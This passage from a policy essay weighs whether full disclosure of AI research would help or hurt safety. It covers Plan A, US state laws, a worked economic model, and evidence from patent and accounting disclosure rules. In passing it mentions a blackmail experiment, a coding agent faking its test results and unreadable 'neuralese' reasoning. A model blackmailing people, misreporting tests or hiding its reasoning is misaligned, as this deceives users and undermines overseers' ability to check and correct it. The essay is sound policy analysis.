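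Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers before METR received them. The companies could remove anything from the published version, and until they had finished doing so, only a tiny group at METR could see and discuss all the evidence. During a separate three-week exercise, the group was one person, who had to avoid giving anything away in meetings with his own manager. Such secrecy is normal at METR, whose *How we protect confidential information* (2026) limits details of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who refer to the models by codename. When the people who wrote the risk report could talk to other experts, those experts raised many points that the small group had missed.

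The essay also explains why openness would make vague rules easier to apply. Several companies have said they intend not to put too much training pressure on their models' chains of thought. A regulator would struggle to define "too much" in advance. If everyone could see the training, outside experts could object when a company went too far, so the rule would need less detail.

This is one person's account, and some of the restrictions it describes are easier to remove than others. The six METR employees who now have inside access at Anthropic no longer have to guess which questions to ask, but they still can't show the underlying evidence to whichever experts they choose, as they could if it were public. The essay's author expects the world to end up with something like this inside access, because total transparency would destroy extremely valuable intellectual property and give up much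 of America's lead over China.

### Objections

A commenter on the announcement of *AI 2040* pointed out that nobody could undo total transparency. Many experts want AI companies to improve their security against hackers, and the plan would have the companies publish much of what hackers want to steal. The commenter suggested that if there are good arguments for both policies, governments should prefer the one they can change later. The plan has a remedy for computer chips, since either side could destroy the datacentres built after the deal if the deal collapsed, but it has no remedy for shared knowledge. A government that regretted the policy could stop further publication, and old research would slowly lose its value, but its rivals would keep everything they had already read.

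Another reader worried that a newly published technique might make an existing open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify, much more dangerous. Guarding the weights of new models would not prevent this. The technique would have to work with little computing power, since Plan A puts most chips under supervision, but many techniques for improving a finished model do.

The risk the authors take most seriously is that published algorithms will help covert projects. Around 1.5 percent of existing chips would remain unaccounted for, and a government could use them to train a secret military AI. Astral Codex Ten reports the authors' calculation that such a project would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Better algorithms could shorten that time. If published research made training ten times as efficient, 1.5 percent of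 the chips could do as much training as 15 percent can now.

The paper responds that keeping algorithms from a determined government is extremely difficult anyway, so it favours slowing the discovery of new ones and letting most progress come from larger training runs. It also treats bad regulation as a greater danger than covert projects. Nobody can measure either risk well, so someone who trusted regulators more, or China less, could reasonably prefer filtered transparency.

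The leading AI companies and much of the US executive branch would probably oppose the plan, as the authors acknowledge. The companies would lose their main advantage over competitors, and the government would be helping China, a geopolitical rival that has more to gain because it is behind. Even if both governments agreed to the plan, they could see a dangerous experiment and still disagree about what to do. Under the plan they would discuss any practice that one of them disliked and perhaps ban it, so they could easily deadlock.

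### A smaller version for the United States

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) considers what the United States could do without China. It calls full transparency less desirable in that case, but adds that this depends on whether Chinese companies would steal the research anyway. It recommends publishing only safety research.

Each developer would have to spend a minimum share of its computing power on safety work, starting at perhaps 5 percent and rising to about 25, or donate that share to nonprofit safety organisations. It would publish the results and nearly all the code. It could withhold material agreed in advance, such as code that reveals how its models are built, and could ask independent auditors for further exceptions. The proposal relies on publication partly because regulators find it hard to tell safety research from research that makes models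 more capable. An auditor would only need to check that the work was public, and could leave others to judge whether it was safety research.

Developers might respond by keeping their best production code out of safety experiments, to avoid revealing it. They would then learn less from the experiments about the models people use. The authors recognise this problem and would adjust the rules by trial and error. Under the smaller version, unlike Plan A, developers would have to share their safety research while keeping most of their other research secret.

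### What the law requires now

Existing law requires much less. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, apply to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. Both impose their heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

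Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework each year that explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, including those from models it uses only internally. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists governance, cybersecurity and the use of recognised standards among the required topics. When the developer releases a new model, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and state whether outside evaluators took part. According to the law firm ZwillGen, a system card can satisfy this requirement, and the developer may remove trade secrets.

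Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or sooner if somebody is in imminent danger. The public may never see these reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that they are exempt from the state's public-records act, though officials can share them with other parts of government. A rival therefore can't count on learning from a developer's accident as it could from Anthropic's voluntary report of its training error.

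New York allows only 72 hours for incident reports, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* by Pozza, Scott and White. Large developers must also send a state regulator summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. They may remove trade secrets from what they publish, but they have to keep the full text for five years and describe and justify each removal, as the law firm Davis Polk explains, so readers will at least know that something is missing.

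The European Union's regulator receives more information than the public does. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to comply with binding duties under the AI Act. Those duties became enforceable in 2026 for new models and will apply to existing ones from 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. Companies that sign this chapter must send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market, as BCLP's *The EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes. Signatories also give technical documentation to businesses that build products on their models, which the Future of Life Institute lists as the code's first commitment.

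CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same core priorities in Illinois's SB 315 and in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and reports that they are influencing a possible federal law.

The blackmail experiment shows how far these disclosure rules are from Plan A. If a developer in California ran it today, the law might require a sentence or two about blackmail in its next risk summary, but only if the developer treated blackmail as part of a catastrophic risk. The developer would not have to disclose the training code, the conversations or the failed attempts. It could describe its safeguards in general terms and keep secret the method that made them work. An earlier California law, mentioned in the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53), requires developers to post documentation about their training data, but not to release the data itself.

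## How full disclosure changes the incentive to pay for safety research

Under total research transparency, a rival could read a developer's safety code on the day the developer ran it. The developer's lead would last only as long as the rival took to notice the method and get it working. Developers would then have less reason to fund safety research, and would probably spend less on some methods. But an industry that shares its results also needs less research, because developers don't each have to pay for the same discovery. Spending could therefore fall a long way without making anyone's AI less safe.

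### A worked example

The example below is only an illustration, and its numbers don't estimate anything about real companies. Four developers each spend an amount s on safety research. Each can use its own results and a share σ of what the other three produce. Together these make up the developer's safety knowledge, K:

K = own s + σ × (the three rivals' spending)

If σ is 0, everyone's research is secret. If σ is 1, everyone can use everything. Each developer chooses its spending to maximise this payoff:

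10 ln(1 + K) + 0.5 × (K − rivals' average K) + d × (sum of rivals' 10 ln(1 + K)) − s

10 ln(1 + K) is the direct benefit of safer products. Because it is logarithmic, each extra unit of knowledge is worth less than the one before, with the first worth about 6.9 and the twentieth about 0.5. The part multiplied by 0.5 is rivalry, the business a developer wins by being safer than its competitors. d measures how far a developer counts its rivals' safety as its own gain, perhaps because a disaster at one company would reduce sales for all of them.

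Suppose a developer considers spending one more unit, at a cost of 1. The direct benefit is 10/(1 + K). Each rival's knowledge also rises by σ, so the developer's lead grows by only 1 − σ, which is worth 0.5(1 − σ). If d is above zero, the developer also gains 30dσ/(1 + K) from its three rivals' extra safety. Spending settles where these benefits add up to the cost:

(10 + 30dσ)/(1 + K) + 0.5(1 − σ) = 1

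Under secrecy the equation reduces to 10/(1 + K) = 0.5, so K is 19. The table gives the other results, assuming all four developers spend the same amount.

| Case | Knowledge each developer can use (K) | Total spending by all four |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 19 | 76 |
| Full sharing, d = 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Full sharing, d = 1/3 | 19 | 19 |
| Full sharing, best for the four together | 39 | 39 |
| Secrecy, no rivalry | 9 | 36 |
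| Full sharing, no rivalry, d = 0 | 9 | 9 |

If developers care nothing about each other's safety, sharing reduces safety, as the argument implies, and each developer ends up with less than half the knowledge it had under secrecy. But if each developer counts a third of its rivals' benefit as its own, sharing leaves safety unchanged at a quarter of the cost, because the four developers spend 19 between them instead of 19 each.

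In this example, the break-even value of d is one third. When d is 0.1, sharing reduces K from 19 to 12, and when d is 0.5, sharing raises K from 19 to 24. The right value of d depends on the kind of failure. It should be close to 1 for a catastrophe that would ruin every developer, and close to 0 for a coding agent that fakes its test results, since rivals lose little when one company's agent does this.

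Rivalry matters just as much. Without it, sharing cuts total spending from 36 to 9 but leaves K unchanged, because developers gained no customers by keeping their methods secret. If d is even slightly above zero, sharing without rivalry increases K. The loss of safety therefore comes from methods that customers notice and pay for, not from those that only prevent rare disasters.

The four developers may also prefer an arrangement that leaves the public worse off. After costs, each gains about 11 under secrecy and 21 under full sharing with d = 0, even though sharing leaves them all with less safety knowledge. Rivalry makes them spend more than is good for their joint profits, as it does for the competing firms in Tsoy's supply chain. That extra spending benefits people who would suffer external harm, but the developers' payoffs do not include this benefit.

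### Which assumptions matter

In the example, copying costs nothing, but real developers also need data, skilled staff and time to make a published method work. If these obstacles let them use only half of each other's work even after full disclosure, σ is 0.5. With d = 0, K falls from 19 to about 12 instead of 9. The obstacles preserve some of the incentive to do research, but they also waste money, because the four developers now spend about 20 in total to have 12 each.

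The example also assumes that a rival's research is as useful to a developer as its own and never duplicates it. When a disclosure law took effect, four developers that had each spent 19 in secret could suddenly use 76. Another unit of knowledge would then be worth only 0.13, so nobody would pay for one. Safety would improve sharply at first, then decline towards 9 as new AI models made the old methods obsolete. If the four had all discovered the same things, there would be no initial improvement.

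In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) separates the same two effects. In the short run, openness spreads existing techniques cheaply. Over a period long enough for new research, a rule that makes ideas harder to profit from may reduce investment in them. A government that judged total transparency by its first year might therefore see mostly the benefits.

Knowledge also protects people only if developers apply it, and applying it may carry a safety tax, meaning higher costs or worse performance. If all four developers could use 19 units of knowledge but applied only half, people would be about as well protected as if the developers had 9 or 10. This problem exists under secrecy too, but paying for research shows some interest in using it, which merely having access to other developers' research does not.

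Finally, the developers in the example are identical. Under full sharing the equation fixes only their total spending, so one of them could pay the whole 9 while the other three paid nothing. Gan finds the same when developers share their capability research. Suppose instead that one developer values safety twice as much as the others, with 20 in place of 10 in its payoff. With d = 0, it would keep spending until K reached 19, and the others would use its research for free. The amount of safety research would then depend on the developer that values safety most, not the average developer. That is reassuring as long as that developer stays in business while paying for everyone else's safety research.

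### How much lead time would be left

One reader objected that the AI Futures Project's plan overstates the loss of incentive because it ignores first-mover advantage. A company that invents something usually sells it first, even if competitors know how it works.

The example can include lead time by treating σ as the share of a method's useful life during which rivals have it. If a method stays useful for a year and rivals take three months to get it working, σ is 0.75. With d = 0, K is then about 10.4, only slightly higher than the 9 under immediate sharing. A six-month delay would raise K to about 12. Lead time restores a good part of the incentive only if it covers a large part of the method's life, so a few weeks could be enough in a field where methods become obsolete quickly.

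Total transparency would also let rivals learn about a method and start testing it sooner. At present, they usually learn about a method after its discoverer has tested it and perhaps built a product around it. Under Plan A, they could read the code for an experiment before anyone knew whether it worked. They would not know which of thousands of experiments to copy, but they could have AI systems watch for promising results and start their own tests the same day.

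Bostrom lists other reasons to do research that remain when results are shared. One is that doing research builds the skill a company needs to use other people's discoveries. A company may also own something that a discovery makes more valuable. For example, a mining company that invents a way to reach difficult ore still profits from its own deposits after competitors copy the technique. A developer whose customers are mostly hospitals and banks might gain in the same way from a reliability method that is less useful for a rival's entertainment chatbot.

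If every developer disclosed everything, openness would help less with recruitment, because no developer could attract people by being more open than the rest.

Bostrom was considering moderate increases in openness, at a time when the leading AI companies published much more of their work than they do now. He concluded that a rule requiring more openness could speed up or slow down technical progress, depending on the context. This is a reason to doubt confident predictions that safety research would collapse or carry on as before.

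### Capability research loses its reward too

The same rule would make capability research public, and developers have even more reason to keep that research secret. Suppose capability research follows the formula in the example with d = 0, but with a rivalry weight of 0.8 because customers notice a more capable product more readily than a safer one. Under secrecy, each developer would have capability knowledge of 49, and the four would spend a total of 196. Under full sharing, both figures would fall to 9.

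Safety's share of all research spending would then rise from 28 to 50 percent, even though safety spending would fall from 76 to 9. Developers would have 1 unit of safety knowledge for each unit of capability knowledge, up from about 0.4. If the danger depends on how far capabilities are ahead of safety methods, the world could be safer with much less safety research.

This is probably the strongest reply, but the effect it relies on would take time. When the law took effect, developers would gain each other's existing research on both capabilities and safety. If none of it overlapped, capability knowledge in the example would jump from 49 to 196, and safety knowledge from 19 to 76. A critic of the plan argued that AI has advanced largely because companies gave their discoveries away. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI and Anthropic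 built their businesses on it. Plan A would also limit capabilities directly. Without those limits, the first effect of disclosure might be faster AI progress.

The AI Futures Project illustrates its case with "neuralese", a form of reasoning inside an AI model that people can't read. Many researchers agree that readable chains of thought help with safety. But each company has a reason to look for a better alternative to them, because a rival may find one first. Under total transparency, a company could stop looking without much worry, since it would see at once if anyone else made a serious attempt. It would also gain little from succeeding, because its rivals could copy the result immediately. Under a weaker system with private government audits, the company would have a reason to resume the research and persuade the government that it was harmless.

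If this works, developers would keep a useful safety method without anyone having to pay for it. But it is unclear why a company should pay for any advantage it must share immediately, including an expensive safety method. Safety methods differ from other advantages only if developers have other reasons to want them, such as fear of a disaster that would hurt every developer.

*AI 2040* describes a company that does risky research despite full disclosure. In its scenario for 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let an AI model learn on the job from fairly little data. Companies and nonprofits around the world quickly notice. The technique could be worth a lot of money, but it could also undermine safety assessments, which rely on studying a model before its release. So even in this scenario, transparency gives others a chance to object early but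 doesn't remove the incentive to look for such techniques.

### Whether openness would slow the race

Gan offers the clearest formal argument that publishing capability research would slow developers down. His model covers the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides how much computing power to put into capability research. Going faster brings profits sooner and improves the developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, but raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin everyone.

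In the model, when three developers are racing, each accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the accumulated danger by at least 8.3 percentage points, measured on a cumulative scale and not as a probability. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 of these points. Another 0.5 arises because each developer counts only a third of the danger it creates, and the remaining 0.25 comes from impatience for profits. If everyone publishes capability findings immediately, nobody can get ahead, so the contest disappears. Each developer's research then also advances the whole industry, so the developer counts the full danger. The required reduction falls to 0.25 points.

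In Gan's illustrative calibration, racing developers put 50 percent of their computing power into capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. With complete and immediate publication, they put in an average of 0.06 percent, take 69 months and face a 6 percent chance. That average is close to a halt, and it would be unwise to take it literally because the model leaves out anything developers earn before the end of the period. Several of the main inputs, including the 18 months and the 75 percent, come from the AI Futures Project, so the calibration isn't independent evidence for that group's plan.

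Gan also names three ways real publication would fall short. A delay gives the publishing developer a head start, private research gives it a reason to speed up again, and foreign rivals can read what it publishes. Total transparency under Plan A would address all three to some extent, because publication would be almost immediate, monitors would look for hidden research, and China would be part of the deal. Transparency in the United States alone would not address the third.

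In the model, Gan first fixes safety spending at 5 percent of computing power, then requires every developer to spend 25 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 percent, but developers use some of the extra safety to race faster, raising their capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their computing power. If this result is at all realistic, disclosure's effect on the race could matter more than its effect on safety budgets.

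Bostrom worried about almost the opposite effect. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. A developer with a comfortable lead can stop for six months to finish a safety mechanism, or accept a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, but one with several rivals just behind it may feel it can do neither. With enough competitors, at least one will probably go ahead without proper safeguards.

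The disagreement is about whether any developer can still win. In Gan's ideal case, every advance reaches all developers at once, including the last one, so no developer gains by hurrying. In Bostrom's case, a developer can still pull ahead if it has more chips or adds a final discovery to the shared stock. Plan A would try to prevent this by supervising the chips and capping capabilities. A country that required publication without such controls would be closer to Bostrom's case, and careful developers there would lose the slack that lets them accept a large safety tax.

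Developers might get some of the benefit of full disclosure by revealing how capable their internal AI models are, but not how they built them. Fudenberg and Koh extend their model so that each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay. Suppose two firms have agreed to develop at half their maximum speed. If the delay is six months, a firm that cheats can gain the equivalent of up to three months' full-speed work before its rival can respond. Whatever the delay, the firms cannot sustain restraint when the risk is low, and they can when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, they can sustain it only if the delay is short enough. Even when the firms can sustain restraint, racing remains a possible outcome.

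Bostrom mentions an earlier model, by Armstrong and colleagues, in which knowing more about rivals' capabilities makes the race worse. In that model, a team takes more risks if it knows the race is close, but it decides only once how careful to be, unlike Fudenberg and Koh's firms.

### What outsiders could see and add

Full disclosure would reveal who applies a safety method as well as who discovers one. The Planned Obsolescence essay predicts that rivals would be quick to report violations. A developer that ignored a cheap and well-known safeguard would have to explain itself to customers, insurers and regulators, which would make wide adoption more likely.

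Visible spending could also help developers cooperate. If the four in the example agreed to fund the amount that is best for the group, each would pay 9.75 and end up about 27 ahead in each period. A developer that stopped paying would gain about 7 more per period until the others noticed. Once they went back to funding only what served their own interests, it would lose about 6 in every later period. A developer therefore benefits from cheating only if the others are slow to notice or it cares little about the future. Under secrecy it could exaggerate its safety work for years, but with public logs the others could see how much computing power it had really used.

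Bostrom suggests that total transparency would make it easier for outsiders to help, and that their help would benefit safety more than capabilities. A developer soon finds out if its AI is less capable than it thought, but it can fool itself about safety for much longer. Outsiders are less likely to share its optimism, and they may also care more about the public good than about the company's sales. Bostrom admits that the argument reverses for an exceptionally careful group, because outsiders might make its work less careful, but adds that most groups probably think they are exceptionally careful.

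He also argues that extra openness may speed up safety research less than other work, because safety research is likely to be fairly open anyway. This argument is less convincing than it was in 2016, because companies have since restricted publication, which leaves more unpublished safety research for a disclosure rule to release.

Developers might respond to outside help by doing less themselves. Suppose outsiders contribute 5 units of research to the example with full sharing and d = 0. The developers still want a total of 9, so they cut their own research from 9 to 4 and safety doesn't improve. Outsiders would have to supply more than 9 to improve it. Bostrom cites a growth model by the economist Saint-Paul in which charitable research can displace so much commercial research that growth slows.

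But in practice, one piece of research often can't replace another. An academic who discovers a new way for AI models to deceive people gives developers something to fix, which could increase what they spend. Outside research probably adds the most when it finds problems or tests ideas that companies would not have tried, and the least when it repeats routine work they would have paid for anyway.

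### Research that makes a developer look bad

The AI Futures Project concedes that total transparency might encourage "safety theater", meaning work that makes a company look safe without making it safer. A developer could avoid research that might embarrass it, such as tests for misbehaviour, because it could not hide the results. Under the project's filtered alternative, only auditors and other companies would see the results.

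Suppose a test is worth 5 to a developer because it would help fix a fault. The test has a 30 percent chance of revealing something alarming, and the publicity would cost the developer 20. The expected cost of publicity is 6, so the developer would run the test if it could keep the result private, but not if it had to publish the result.

Under Plan A, however, outsiders could buy computing time and run the test themselves. If they were certain to do so, the developer would face the same expected cost of 6 whether or not it ran the test. It would therefore do better to run the test and gain the 5, preferably early enough to announce the remedy along with the problem. The threat of outside testing works best for obvious tests. A developer's own staff may be the only people who suspect a strange new fault, and they could decide not to investigate.

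Universal disclosure might also make each failure less embarrassing, because journalists would find it harder to single out the most candid company. But frequent alarming results could lead people to ignore the serious ones.

A developer could still fill the public record with tests it expected to pass. Outsiders would see that it had run them, but would also need to know what it had left out. Researchers might also write fewer frank notes if they expected reporters and lawyers to read them. The neuralese example and safety theater both arise because visibility discourages research the public would dislike, and the public may dislike a bad test result as much as a dangerous new technique.

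### Sharing on narrower terms

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, studies a leader that shares some of its knowledge in return for restraint. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The bargain resembles the one in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers countries that give up nuclear weapons help with civilian nuclear power.

In the model, two states compete to develop a transformative AI, and one is ahead. Research costs money, succeeds by chance and sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states. The states can make a deal in which the one that is behind stops doing research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, both go back to racing. The state that is behind gets tested technology for free, and the leader gets a guaranteed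 win. They also avoid paying for the same discoveries twice and suffer fewer accidents.

Whether both states will accept a deal depends on how many discoveries ahead the leader is. If the gap is small, the trailing state would rather try to overtake. If it is large, the leader may have little to fear from a race and so little reason to share. For one set of parameter values, both accept only when the gap is two, because the trailing state refuses at one and the leader refuses at three or more. For other values, a large gap causes no difficulty, either because the trailing state gives up on its own or because the leader shares to avoid the accidents that its rival's research would cause.

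A leader can keep a rival out of the race by sharing knowledge when offering money would fail. The rival would refuse money because it would expect the leader to stop paying once the rival could no longer catch up. Shared knowledge keeps the rival close enough to start racing again, which gives the leader a lasting reason to honour the deal.

Under total transparency, the leader loses this bargaining tool because it can't withhold its next discovery from a state that cheats. Publication also shrinks the gap, which makes overtaking more tempting. Plan A would have to rely on its control of chips instead. The model doesn't include spending on safety, although Stafford and Trager note that a deal would reduce the pressure to cut corners. The model also concerns states, and a deal in which one company agreed to stop competing with another would probably break antitrust law.

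A 2026 proposal called internal model transparency would make companies share finished AI models but not research. Once a developer started using a new model internally, it would have to let researchers at other developers use the model too. The proposal targets the advantage a company gets from using its own AI to build a better one. Companies value that advantage. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude after OpenAI staff had used Anthropic's coding tool shortly before the launch of GPT-5.

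Suppose Anthropic has the best coding model and Google DeepMind has better data for scientific work. Under the proposal, DeepMind could use Claude to help train its own science model, while Anthropic would have no right to DeepMind's data. Each company would therefore have more reason to let a rival pay for better coding ability. The proposal relies on this free riding to slow the race, whereas free riding is the problem for safety methods. The proposal would also let rivals test each other's internal models for dangerous behaviour.

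The United States could adopt this rule without China, and inspectors would have far less to check than under total transparency. But they would have to make sure companies didn't supply a weakened version or charge an absurd price. The proposal's author accepts that the rule might speed up AI progress at first by helping weaker companies catch up, and that companies would still want better coding models because customers pay for them.

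The main attraction for safety research is that a developer could keep its methods secret, except for what a rival can learn by imitating the finished model. The table applies the worked example to the main policies, using rivalry weights of 0.5 for safety and 0.8 for capabilities, and d = 0.

| Policy | Safety knowledge per developer | Capability knowledge per developer |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 19 | 49 |
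| Total research transparency | 9 | 9 |
| Publishing safety research only | 9 | 49 |
| Internal model transparency | About 19 | Between 9 and 49 |

Publishing only safety research gives the worst balance in the table, because it removes the commercial reward for safety and leaves the reward for capabilities intact. The AI Futures Project recommends such a policy for the United States alone, but combines it with a minimum share of computing power for safety work. The example suggests that this minimum is essential for methods that win customers, because it replaces the incentive that publication removes. If d were 1/3, safety knowledge would be 19 in every row, and publication would only make it cheaper. For methods that prevent disasters but win no customers, publication would not reduce safety knowledge even if d were 0.

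## What happened when firms in other industries shared or disclosed research

No AI developer has worked under full transparency, so evidence about its effect on safety research has to come by analogy from other industries. In the worked example with four developers, the outcome depended on how much business a developer wins by being safer than its rivals and how much it suffers when a rival has an accident. Companies in other industries have faced both effects. Economists have studied how research spending changes when rivals can see the results, and the history of safety programmes gives some idea of when competitors still cooperate.

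### When rivals use a company's science

Many companies let their scientists publish, which gives rivals the results for free. *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2020) examined how this affected 3,807 listed American manufacturers between 1980 and 2015. It counted patents that cite a company's scientific papers. A citation in the company's own patent probably means that the company used its research, while one in a competitor's patent probably means that the research spilled over.

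Companies published more when they used their own science and less when rivals used it. In the estimate used for the study's main calculations, a 10 percent rise in citations by rivals was associated with about 1.5 percent fewer papers two years later, while a 10 percent rise in a company's citations of its own research was associated with about 0.8 percent more. The stock market also valued a company's research less when rivals used it.

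These comparisons could easily mislead, because good research attracts citations from everybody and a promising new field leads all companies to do more research at once. Arora and colleagues therefore used tax credits for research, which vary between American states. A rival that gets a generous credit patents more, and so cites more, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the papers it cites. This adjustment nearly doubled the estimated effect of rivals' use, though Arora and colleagues don't claim to have proved cause and effect.

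The effect of any one citation is modest, but rivals have become much more likely to use each other's science. *The risk of research* (2021), the American Economic Association's summary of the paper, reports that patents were about equally likely to cite a company's own research and a rival's in 1990, but twice as likely to cite a rival's by 2015. Arora and colleagues calculate that changes in who uses corporate science could explain up to 40 percent of the fall in corporate publishing over the period they studied.

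A company may publish fewer papers because it does less research or because it keeps its results secret. Research fell from over 31 percent of American companies' research and development budgets in 1985 to about 20 percent in 2008, which suggests that some of the decline in papers came from doing less research. But some companies probably responded to copying by keeping their results secret. An AI developer could not do that under total transparency, so it might cut its research by more than these manufacturers did.

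In the same study, however, companies whose patents drew more on rivals' science got more patents from a given research budget. Companies also tended to publish more when their rivals published more, which fits Cohen and Levinthal's argument that a company needs researchers of its own in order to use other people's discoveries.

Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto is the usual example of a company funding research that other firms profited from, including Apple, Microsoft and 3Com. But Arora and colleagues point out that inventions close to Xerox's main business, such as the laser printer, repaid the investment for a time. Similarly, an AI developer can still benefit from developing a safety method despite some copying, if using the method on its own models is valuable enough.

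Two features of AI make the comparison less reassuring. First, the leading AI developers sell very similar products, so more of the spillover would reach direct rivals. Most companies that used a manufacturer's science were not its close competitors. When each citation was weighted by how far the two companies' markets overlapped, the average fell from 8.6 to 3.1 a year. Second, patents work badly for most safety methods. The decline in corporate science was smallest in the life sciences, perhaps because patents work best there.

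### When the law made companies publish their accounts

European law requires companies with limited liability to publish their financial statements, but lets each country excuse smaller private firms from most of the requirement. The size limits differ between countries, so a firm of a given size may have to reveal its profits in one country but not in another. Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke (2019), in *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation*, used these differences to study innovation in up to 26 countries between 2000 and 2018. To avoid mistaking a country with unusually large firms for one with unusually strict rules, they calculated what share of each industry a country's rules would cover if every country had the same mix of firm sizes.

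Requiring another 10 percent of an industry's firms to report was associated with a 5 percent fall in the share of firms that innovate, for example from 40 percent to 38 percent. The average firm also spent less on innovation, but the industry's total spending did not fall, because a few firms, mostly large ones, spent more.

Breuer and colleagues then found that the effect was negative for the firms that had to report and positive for their competitors, suppliers and customers. Under the rules, firms developed fewer innovations of their own but imitated as much as before. Their profit margins also fell, as one would expect if competitors were using the accounts to find profitable markets. Breuer and colleagues cite a survey in which 61 percent of private European firms worried that competitors would read their accounts, and 48 percent admitted downloading a competitor's.

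Germany provides a second test because it had the same law but hardly enforced it until 2007. Compliance then rose from 5–10 percent to over 90 percent, and the accounts of more than 900,000 firms became public. In the local markets most affected, fewer firms innovated and total spending on innovation fell. The fall came mainly from small markets with only one or two firms, where disclosure could reveal a firm's secrets but gave it few nearby firms to learn from.

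Financial accounts reveal that an idea makes money, and perhaps where a firm is investing, but not how the idea works. Publishing code and experiments would presumably hurt the disclosing firm more, but it would also teach other firms far more, so the European results don't show which effect would be larger in AI. They do give a reason to look at individual developers as well as the industry total, because total safety spending could hold up after a disclosure rule even if several smaller developers stopped spending.

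The largest firms had to report under every country's rules, so the shift towards large firms may only reflect which firms newly had to report. The innovation survey also counts anything new to the firm as innovation, even if a competitor has sold it for years. Breuer and colleagues checked their results against patents and narrower survey questions, but the measures didn't always agree.

### When patent applications stopped being secret

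A change in American patent law is a closer parallel to the disclosure of research. Before the change, applicants could keep an invention secret until the patent office granted the patent, which took more than three years on average. The American Inventors Protection Act required the office to publish most applications after 18 months, starting with those filed on 29 November 2000. More than two dozen Nobel laureates had written to the Senate to oppose the change, arguing that it would discourage invention and hurt small inventors in particular.

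Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, compared 316,563 American patent applications with patents on the same inventions filed at the European Patent Office. The European office had always published after 18 months, so the change made only the American half of each pair public sooner. After the change, the American patents received 14.7 percent more citations from later patents over ten years than the comparison with their European counterparts would predict. They also received their first few citations 25 to 29 percent sooner. Other inventors were apparently learning more from the American patents, and learning it faster.

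Earlier publication also seems to have prevented some wasted work. Very similar patents became slightly less similar, and applicants abandoned fewer applications, as one would expect if inventors could see that someone else had already made the same invention. This is some of the better evidence for the savings from sharing in the worked example.

Researchers disagree about how the rule affected research and development spending. Hegde and colleagues found that companies whose applications became public about 16 months sooner than the average company's raised their spending by 4 percent. But *Can Disclosure Regulation Impede Innovation?* (Valentine, 2019) found that affected companies cut theirs by 10 to 13 percent relative to their size. Valentine compared companies whose applications had typically stayed secret for more than 18 months with those whose applications had not, over the five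 years before and after the change. The largest quarter of companies hardly changed their spending, while smaller ones cut theirs and lost market share.

The two studies measured exposure to the rule differently. Valentine used each company's own record of secrecy, which depends partly on where and how it chose to file. Hegde and colleagues used the typical delays in the technologies a company worked on. A company in a field with long delays lost perhaps two years of secrecy, but it could also read other companies' applications two years earlier. A single measure of exposure combines what the company gave away with what it received, so small differences in method could change the direction of the result.

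A third study, Kim's *Mandatory corporate patent disclosures and innovation* (2019), tried to separate the two effects. It found that the rule encouraged companies to innovate by giving them access to the science in other companies' applications, but discouraged them by exposing their own business plans. This seems the most believable of the three accounts because it can explain why the other two disagree. Kim also found that companies with the most to lose began writing their applications in ways that hid their commercial intentions. Under total transparency, AI developers could similarly obscure their work by labelling experiments badly or writing code that only they can follow.

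Disclosure can help the company that discloses if it has something to sell. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* (Hegde and Luo, 2018) found that biomedical inventors signed licences about 10 months sooner after a US law required most patent applications to be published 18 months after filing. Buyers could read the application and judge what the invention was worth. Arrow had pointed out that buyers can't value an idea until they see it, and no longer need to pay for it once they have. Publication eases that problem, but only for inventors who have a patent or expect one.

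Earlier publication may also have changed who owned the companies. In a study of 1,916 firms described in IESE's *When patent disclosure attracts the wrong crowd* (2026), the firms most affected attracted more short-term investors in the months before their applications became public. Those investors tended to sell after publication. Long-term investors, whom companies planning years of research usually prefer, didn't change their holdings.

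The patent rule was much milder than total transparency would be. It gave inventors 18 months of secrecy, which is longer than many AI methods stay useful, and it left their patents intact. Inventors could also opt out if they gave up patent protection abroad, which they did for 8.6 percent of applications. If Valentine is right that smaller companies cut their research under a rule this mild, immediate publication without patents should worry a small AI developer a good deal. A developer that is behind might still benefit, because it would learn more from other developers' research than it would reveal.

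### Two models of shared security information

Cybersecurity is closer to AI safety in that companies share knowledge about how to prevent harm. In 1998 the US government began encouraging industries to set up centres where competitors could exchange information about attacks and defences. Two teams of economists modelled how this would affect security spending and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

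*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each spend money to protect their data. When they share security information, part of what one firm spends also protects the other. Each firm then spends less than it would without sharing. Security can rise, fall or stay the same, depending on how easily a partner's information replaces a firm's own efforts.

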